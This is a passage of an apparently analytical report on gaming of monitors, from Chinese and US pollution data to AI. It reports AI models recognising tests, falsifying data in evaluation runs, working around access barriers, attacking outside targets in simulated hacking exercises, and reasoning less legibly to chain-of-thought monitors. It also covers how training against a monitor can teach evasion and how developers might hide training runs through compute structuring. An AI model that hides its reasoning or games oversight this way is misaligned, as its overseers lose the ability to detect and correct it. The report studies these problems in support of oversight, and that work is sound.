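These are logarithmic changes, so the 51% is about 40% in ordinary terms. The satellite also measures pollution from other sources, which is one reason to expect a smaller fall in its data. In the less strict regions, the fall it measured was 64% as large as the one the plants recorded. At the same ratio, it would have measured a fall of about 33% in the strictest regions, but its data are not compatible with a fall that large. The strictest regions supplied only 190 monthly observations, probably from seven or eight plants, so the result needs repeating on a larger sample.

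Some plants may have falsified their readings or left out hours with high emissions. They could also have run dirtier boilers that had no monitor, which would have moved pollution within the plant while the readings stayed accurate. Cheating was far from universal, since only about half the hourly readings in the strictest regions met the new limit after the deadline, and plants that falsified readings would presumably have reported ones that met it.

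The penalties probably did little to deter plants from falsifying data. Karplus and colleagues note that falsifying data had historically cost a plant less than exceeding the limit. If, for example, the fine were $100,000 for excess emissions and $30,000 for false data, a plant that paid only the second would save money by falsifying, even if the regulator caught it every time. The researchers recommend stiffer penalties for false data, and monitors that run on every boiler whenever it operates.

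Hiring an outside company to run the monitors doesn't necessarily solve this. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studied firms that operate air-quality stations for Chinese cities. It found a clear drop in pollution around the time a city signed other contracts with the firm that ran its monitors, so the contracts may have bought favourable treatment.

An AI developer is in much the same position as the coal plants if it owns its hardware and supplies the readings meant to reveal concealed training.

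### Three tests for gaming

The most useful test is to compare the monitor's figures with an independent measure, as all three main studies did. An AI company could compare its recorded fraud with banks' reports. The two will rarely match exactly, so the company should check whether they rise and fall together. If recorded fraud falls by 40% after managers start getting bonuses for lowering it, but bank losses linked to the service stay flat, the record is probably unreliable.

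Another test is to look for bunching, an unusually large number of results just on the right side of a threshold. Suppose a regulator audits any AI company whose rate of serious violations exceeds 1%. Based on the companies further from the limit, we would expect about 17 companies to report between 0.9% and 1.0%, and 16 between 1.0% and 1.1%. If 30 are just below the limit and three are just above it, about 13 have probably adjusted something.

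Bunching doesn't prove that the figures are false, because a company may have improved until it was just inside the limit and then stopped. A lack of bunching is even weaker evidence that the figures are true. Greenstone and colleagues cite earlier studies that found suspicious patterns in Chinese data around one threshold of the pollution index. Those studies couldn't show how far the manipulation extended beyond that threshold, but the jump in the figures when monitoring was automated suggests that it was widespread. The data showed no bunching after automation.

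The third test compares how people or models behave when they know they are being observed with how they behave when they don't. Suppose violations occur in 2% of sessions when observation is announced and 3% when it isn't. The announced figure then understates violations by a third, and we would have to multiply it by 1.5 to correct it.

The operator should choose at random which sessions get the announcement. With 500 sessions in each group, it would expect 10 violations in one and 15 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. It needs about 3,800 sessions per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference in rates at the usual significance level.

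This calculation assumes that nobody in the unannounced group suspects anything. If 40% of that group recognise the observation and behave as though it had been announced, the measured 3% is a mixture. With v as the true unobserved rate,

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × v = 3%,

so v is about 3.7%, and the announced figure understates violations by about 45% instead of a third. With current AI models, this is a serious practical problem.

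### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined Astra before its release. According to OpenAI, statements that it was being tested appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting. Astra rarely misbehaved. In one task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, its immediate predecessor. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because of its test awareness and the short testing period.

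Tests that use real work seem harder to recognise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, with another model simulating the computer's responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra's rate was much higher in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that test awareness does not fully explain Astra's lower count, but a model might recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

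Test awareness may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right about the flaws it noticed. If it attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their permitted scope. The institute is running more experiments to find out how much the belief matters.

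OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to show. OpenAI looks for such cases by having another model read the first model's reasoning. This method can't establish that the reasoning caused the action, and it misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

### When written reasoning becomes less reliable

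Monitors that read a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can catch misbehaviour that is nearly impossible to detect from actions alone. If a model deliberately does badly at a safety-research task, the result looks the same as a genuine failure, but the reasoning may reveal the intention.

Researchers knew by 2025 that this signal might not last. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that year calling it valuable but "fragile". Evidence from early 2026 was encouraging. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, describes tests in which OpenAI gave 13 models simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The models could not reliably follow them, which suggested they would also struggle to hide anything.

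Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra controlled its reasoning significantly better than earlier models and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor changed its reasoning enough for the monitor to miss some misbehaviour. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning.

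Astra's production monitor reads both reasoning and actions, so the results for that combination matter most. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra had "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol at most output lengths. Forkast reports that monitoring of actions alone had improved, which should help catch obviously destructive acts but not the deliberately poor research.

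OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. These are fair points, because a model that can evade a monitor may have no tendency to do so.

But the decline in monitoring also makes some of the improvements harder to interpret. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra received 34 serious flags while Sol received 73. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, which would mean about 91 cases in all. If Astra also had 91 cases, a drop in the detection rate to 37% could explain the whole improvement.

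It probably doesn't, because Astra also improved in tests that judged its actions. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Still, a developer that reports a fall in flags should also publish the monitor's detection rate for each model.

### Training a model against its own monitor

If developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor flags it, the model can avoid the penalty either by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

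Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and the monitor detects 80% of these cases, so it flags 8% of tasks. After training, the monitor flags only 1%. The model may now misbehave in 1.25% of tasks, with the monitor still detecting 80% of cases. Or it may still misbehave in 10% of tasks, with the monitor detecting only 10% of cases. Training rewards both outcomes equally, and we can't tell from the flag rate which one occurred.

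Planted test cases may not reveal the problem either. If people wrote them before the training, they resemble the old misbehaviour, and the monitor may still catch 80% of them. The developer would need fresh cases from the newly trained model, or a measure that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as whether files went missing.

A developer can also create this pressure indirectly, by training several versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest flags. Even if the developer never uses flags as a penalty, this selects partly for whatever the monitor misses. The pressure is much weaker than in direct training, because the developer chooses among a handful of versions rather than millions of actions.

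Astra's case suggests that avoiding direct penalties on a model's reasoning may not be enough to stop the model from learning to control it. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during training, although OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant part of the training directly graded that reasoning. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the model's design weren't responsible. The control grew along with the model's ability to work without written reasoning, but OpenAI has not established the cause.

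### Weighing the remedies

Random unannounced checks work best when gaming the monitor depends on knowing when a check will happen. They would suit checking a company's human reviewers or customers, and running them with software is much cheaper than sending staff to collect air samples. They work less well on a model that recognises a test by its content rather than its timing. For models, the best unannounced check is probably a random sample of real use, though this reduces privacy.

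Independent measurement is stronger, because changing the record doesn't change the independent figure. But it is hard to find an equivalent of the satellite for AI. Bank losses can be used to measure fraud, and deleted files to measure carelessness by agents, but people outside a company may be unable to tell that a model has quietly done poor research. The independent body also needs protection from influence. A regulator could assign auditors to companies, pay the auditors from a common fund, and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

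Keeping monitoring separate from training keeps the monitor's results useful as evidence, but a developer that never learned from flagged cases would leave known faults in place. A reasonable compromise is to trace a flagged case to its cause and fix the cause, as OpenAI did when it rewrote instructions that had encouraged an agent to work around restrictions. The developer can then check the fix with a second monitor and test cases that the training team has never seen. OpenAI does part of this with Astra. It built several of its alignment tests after training had finished, and half the prompts in one set of security tests came from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. Once a developer uses a test to choose the next version, the test starts to lose its independence, so somebody has to write new ones.

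Limited disclosure means withholding details that would help someone evade a monitor. In the US air-quality programme, the agency could have published that it measured one day in six without publishing the dates. An AI company can likewise publish its coverage, detection rates, delays and false alarms while keeping its exact thresholds and the wording of its tests private. AI companies have an extra reason to be careful about what they publish, because descriptions of a monitor can end up in the text used to train later models.

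### What secrecy costs the public

Secrecy protects bad monitors as well as good ones. If a company won't say what it monitors or how often its monitor is wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the monitor works, and a user who loses an account by mistake has no way to challenge the decision. A company could also withhold embarrassing results by calling them security-sensitive. The public knows that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol only because OpenAI chose to publish this.

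People also act on accurate information. When Chinese cities' readings became automatic and public, online searches for anti-pollution face masks roughly tripled, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. The change came with a lot of publicity about air pollution, so Greenstone and colleagues can't say how much of the increase came from better figures. But searches rose more in cities that had understated their pollution, where some people had presumably gone without protection because they believed the old numbers.

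Giving different people different amounts of detail would resolve much of the conflict. An auditor could see everything, including the thresholds and the missed cases, and publish its conclusions along with the figures that don't help evaders. The company could release older test cases once it has replaced them, so outside researchers can check the auditor's work. Users whom the monitor has flagged could get the general reason and a human review without seeing the score. The public would still rely on the auditor for anything recent, and a company could delay publication indefinitely by claiming that an old test was still in use. The rules should therefore set a deadline for the company to publish each test, and let only the auditor extend it.

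## Judging what compute monitoring could prevent

An auditor could confirm that a monitor detects concealed training and that nobody has tampered with its readings, and still not know whether it prevents harm. Training a model rarely hurts anyone directly, and the harm usually comes later, when somebody misuses the model or it does damage on its own. So the case for compute monitoring depends on a longer chain of events than the case for a scam monitor.

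### From a training run to a harm that doesn't happen

| Step | Evidence so far | What proponents have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor covers the hardware | Cloud companies already keep usage records | Little important hardware is outside its coverage |
| The monitor recognises a large training run | Laboratory tests and a simulation | The results hold in commercial data centres |
| Somebody identifies the owner of the run | Customer checks in banking, and some in computing | Shell companies don't hide the owner |
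| A rule applies, and an authority enforces it in time | Rules exist for some training and some customers | The authority acts before the run ends |
| The developer abandons, delays or changes the model | None from compute monitoring | The developer doesn't finish the model elsewhere |
| The harm doesn't happen | Misuse of existing models shows that harm is possible | The amount of compute is a good guide to danger |

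The evidence gets weaker further down the table. There seems to be no public case of an authority stopping an undeclared training run that workload classification had revealed.

Identifying the owner can take longer than a training run. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the US investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024, asked the chip maker Nvidia for records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. The investigation was still open in November 2026. A large training run might last three months, so a developer could have completed several in that time.

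To reduce harm, the rule also has to change what the developer does. A ban could prevent a model from being built, but a duty to test the model for dangers reduces harm only if the developer fixes a danger it finds or decides not to release the model.

### What cloud companies could contribute

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify customers' work, cut off those who break the rules, protect models from theft, and keep records of who used how much computing.

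Cloud companies can measure how much compute a customer uses more reliably than they can verify who the customer is. Multiplying the number of chips rented by their speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the compute used in any training run on those chips. Customers can hardly falsify this figure, because the cloud company bills them for the rental. They can more easily fake a name, an address or a location.

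Very few customers rent enough hardware to train the largest models. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. With so few such customers, a cloud company could investigate each one thoroughly, as banks do with high-risk clients, including by commissioning a report on who ultimately owns the business. It would then ask the customer to declare the intended work, check the declaration with a classifier and follow up doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the company reports its suspicions to a regulator. They present this scheme as a conceptual model that is not ready for use.

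### The rules in late 2026

Heim and colleagues built their proposal around a US executive order from October 2023. The order required developers to report very large training runs, and directed the government to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs. The Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting was administratively workable, but nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company had a reason to lie.

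| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for large models | In force | Models whose developers report more than 10^25 operations |
| US reports of large training runs under the 2023 order | Rescinded in January 2025 | Nothing |
| US rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Chinese and some other foreign companies that rent a lot of computing power |
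| US Chip Security Act | Part of a defence bill, not yet law | The country a chip is in |
| US Cloud Security Act | Proposed in June | Suspected misuse that cloud companies choose to report |

EU law presumes that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Ansari points out that developers supply the figures themselves and that no government can check them independently. The UK tests models before release only if their developers agree.

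The remote-access rule is the biggest recent change. The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, China and certain other countries. The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones.

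The rule relies on customer checks. Chip suppliers have to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so it's too early to measure the rule's effect.

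The limit is low, at about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By Heim and colleagues' figures, that many chips would need almost 20 years to perform 10^26 operations. But the rule depends mainly on who the customer is, not on how dangerous the work is, so a company from an unrestricted country could train the same model in the same data centre.

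Workload classification could help enforce one exception to the limit, which covers chips used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products or videos. A data centre has to file a notice with BIS to use the exception. A restricted customer could therefore claim to be recommending videos while training a language model, and only some check on the workload would reveal this.

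The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had previously said export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed that bill in January. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The same article reports that Nvidia will stop selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

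The Chip Security Act may soon add a way to track where chips are. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Knowing a chip's location would help to reveal smuggling, but not who is renting the chip or what they are doing with it. The Cloud Security Act, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but wouldn't require them to.

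### When the work moves or splits up

Developers can avoid a monitored cloud by using a different company, a different country or their own hardware. Something similar seems to have happened after the chip controls on China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. NDTV Profit cites JPMorgan's finding that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began. A billing address doesn't show where the chips went, and demand for AI grew enormously over the same period. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a fall in sales to China reduces the computing available to Chinese developers by the same amount.

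The new rule applies to the chips and their users across borders, which partly answers the objection. It also adds licence requirements for those four countries and Brazil. But it can't cover data centres that run entirely on hardware outside US control.

A developer still within reach of the rules can also split its work among several cloud companies so that each part falls below the reporting threshold. This is called compute structuring, after structuring in banking, where someone divides a deposit into small sums to avoid a report.

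If the reporting threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer could buy 3 × 10^25 from each of four cloud companies. No company would see a reportable run, but combining their records would reveal a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The developer could also rent 60,000 chips from five companies in turn, for 18 days each, and each company would record only about 2 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the speed of the work as well as the total, because 60,000 chips could reach the threshold in 90 days even if the customer leaves after 18. Cloud companies also measure the data entering and leaving their machines, so they might notice a partly trained model being transferred to the next company.

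Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, developed a detection method based on what they considered realistic assumptions about cloud companies' capabilities. They analysed the ways an adversary might split up the work and concluded that the method could detect them efficiently, but they did not test it with real customers. Rahman and Tajdari note that the method relies on each cloud company being able to classify its own workloads. If developers can disguise training as something else at every company, the combined records will show a lot of computing but no training run.

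The records also have to identify the same customer at different companies. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests a mechanism for companies to share information about such purchases. A developer with four unconnected shell companies could still look like four customers. There would also be false alarms, because many honest businesses use several clouds to reduce costs or keep running during an outage.

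Splitting the work over private sites creates other risks for the developer. If a covert run uses 20 sites and inspectors have an independent 10% chance of visiting each one during the run, they have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of visiting at least one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that inspecting a single site can yield evidence that exposes the rest. It also estimates that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost about $441 million under one proposed set of restrictions, which would leave financial records for investigators to find. But inspectors can't visit sites they don't know about, and a government hiding a project could conceal both the sites and the spending.

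### How much time a compute limit buys

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, so any fixed limit loses force. If a capability needs r times less compute each year, the time until a limit that cuts compute by a factor of L stops preventing it is

t = ln(L) / ln(r).

Suppose a dangerous capability currently needs 10^26 operations, and monitoring successfully holds everyone to a tenth of that. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, the limit stops working after ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years, if nothing else changes. The rate matters a lot:

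| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Delay from a tenfold limit | Delay from a hundredfold limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

If a developer evades the limit and doubles its hidden computing power each year, the delay in the example falls from 2.1 years to ln(10) / ln(6), or about 1.3 years. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a limit might also slow the improvements that undermine it. A regulator could maintain the delay by cutting the limit to a third each year, but the rule would then apply to many more companies.

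A fixed threshold also becomes too broad. According to Ansari, the compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, a factor of 16 in two years, so more and more ordinary models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26. That would limit it to models that are large by today's standards and spare developers of ordinary models some paperwork, but it may miss dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, each dangerous capability would be achievable below the threshold 2.1 years sooner.

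The US remote-access limit of 750 chips leaves a wider margin, because it is one-eightieth of the 60,000 in Heim and colleagues' estimate. At the same rate of improvement, it would take about four years before 750 such chips could do in 90 days what now takes 60,000.

Compute monitoring doesn't help much when the harmful activity needs little compute. Someone can write scam messages with an existing model, or retrain an open-weight one on a few machines. Monitoring could still help in two ways. It could lead developers of large models to add safeguards or protect the weights from theft before small-scale misuse becomes possible. It could also reveal large-scale use, because running more copies of a model, or running them faster, takes more compute. It might therefore detect someone running 100,000 hacking agents but not five.

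### What nuclear safeguards can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspections have goals, set in advance, for how much missing material the agency should be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. For separated plutonium, it should be able to detect a loss of 8 kilograms within about a month. Regulators could usefully copy this approach for compute. If they fix the goals beforehand, tests can show that the monitoring has failed, and nobody can redefine success afterwards.

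The IAEA also relies on countries' declarations, which inspectors then verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes something similar for AI chips. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre, install cameras to make sure they stay there, and check the operator's records of what each chip did. The operator would then have to show that its unexplained chip time was too little for a prohibited run. Ansari adds that chips don't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves visible signs, which is how the IAEA uses seals.

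But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. A prohibited run needs 5.4 million, so the operator has to account for more than 40% of its chip time to rule one out. If the run needs a tenth as much 2.1 years later, the operator has to account for more than 94%. An error rate that was acceptable in the first year could therefore be too high for the system to detect a prohibited run by the third.

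The unexplained time also adds up across sites. If twenty operators each left 3,000 chips' worth of time unexplained, the total would be 60,000 chips' worth, enough for the original run if the chips could train efficiently as one system. Scher and Thiergart consider such distributed training a serious difficulty and suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still exchange enough data to answer users' questions, but not enough to train a large model with other groups.

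Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, but a chip looks the same after a prohibited training run as it does after a month of weather forecasting. If inspectors discover that plutonium is missing a month after it disappears, a government may still be able to recover it before anyone builds a weapon. But somebody can copy a finished model in minutes, so if inspectors discover a training run after it ends, seizing the computers won't necessarily recover every copy. The deadline for detecting a prohibited run therefore has to come before the run ends, perhaps when it is a third complete.

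Scher and Thiergart think many international agreements on AI could be verified with enough political will, even if governments need verification soon. They say most of the technical methods need years of development, but physical access can often replace them. Whether rival governments would grant that access is a political question, and we can't settle it by testing a classifier.

### A trial with test teams

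Catastrophes are too rare to count in a trial, so a reasonable substitute is to measure how long a determined team takes to produce a model with a fixed capability. This time depends on detection, identification, enforcement and any attempt to go elsewhere, so it covers most of the steps from monitoring to preventing harm. The capability can be harmless, such as a certain score on a translation test.

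The trial could work as follows, with invented numbers. An independent body recruits 48 teams of engineers and gives each a budget to train a small model, which takes 64 chips about ten days. The trial's rules treat any unlicensed run of more than 10,000 chip-hours as prohibited. Each team's run needs about 15,000, so the teams have to hide it or split it up. They may use false company names and any provider, including ones outside the trial, and the fastest win a prize. The independent body assigns them at random to three groups:

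| Group | What the cloud companies do about alerts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary checks | Take no action on them |
| Separate monitoring | Each company acts on its own alerts |
| Shared monitoring | Companies combine their records and act on the results |

The companies run the same monitors on every customer, and their reviewers don't know which customers are test teams. When reviewers decide to suspend a test team, the independent body lets the suspension take effect only if the team is in a group that can be suspended. It also keeps the first two groups out of the combined records. Leaving some teams alone is much easier to justify ethically than in a fraud trial, because their models are harmless.

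The main outcome is the number of days until a team hands over a model that passes the test. The evaluator records any team that hasn't finished after 60 days as unfinished, and compares the share of teams in each group that had finished by each date. The companies also record how many honest customers they investigated or interrupted by mistake, and how much customer data reviewers saw.

If teams with ordinary checks take 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of six days, 16 teams per group would give a simple two-group comparison about an 80% chance of detecting a six-day delay. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $2.2 million, plus the teams' pay. Comparing the second and third groups would also test, under realistic conditions, Seferis and Fist's claim about structuring.

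The organisers can't convert a six-day delay in a small run into months for a large one, because small runs are easier to hide among other customers' work, while large ones need hardware that few companies can supply. They could repeat the trial at two or three sizes to see how the delay changes with size. They would also need separate evidence that defenders would use the delay to prepare. The teams would resemble private companies more than governments, which can build their own data centres and order their cloud companies not to cooperate.
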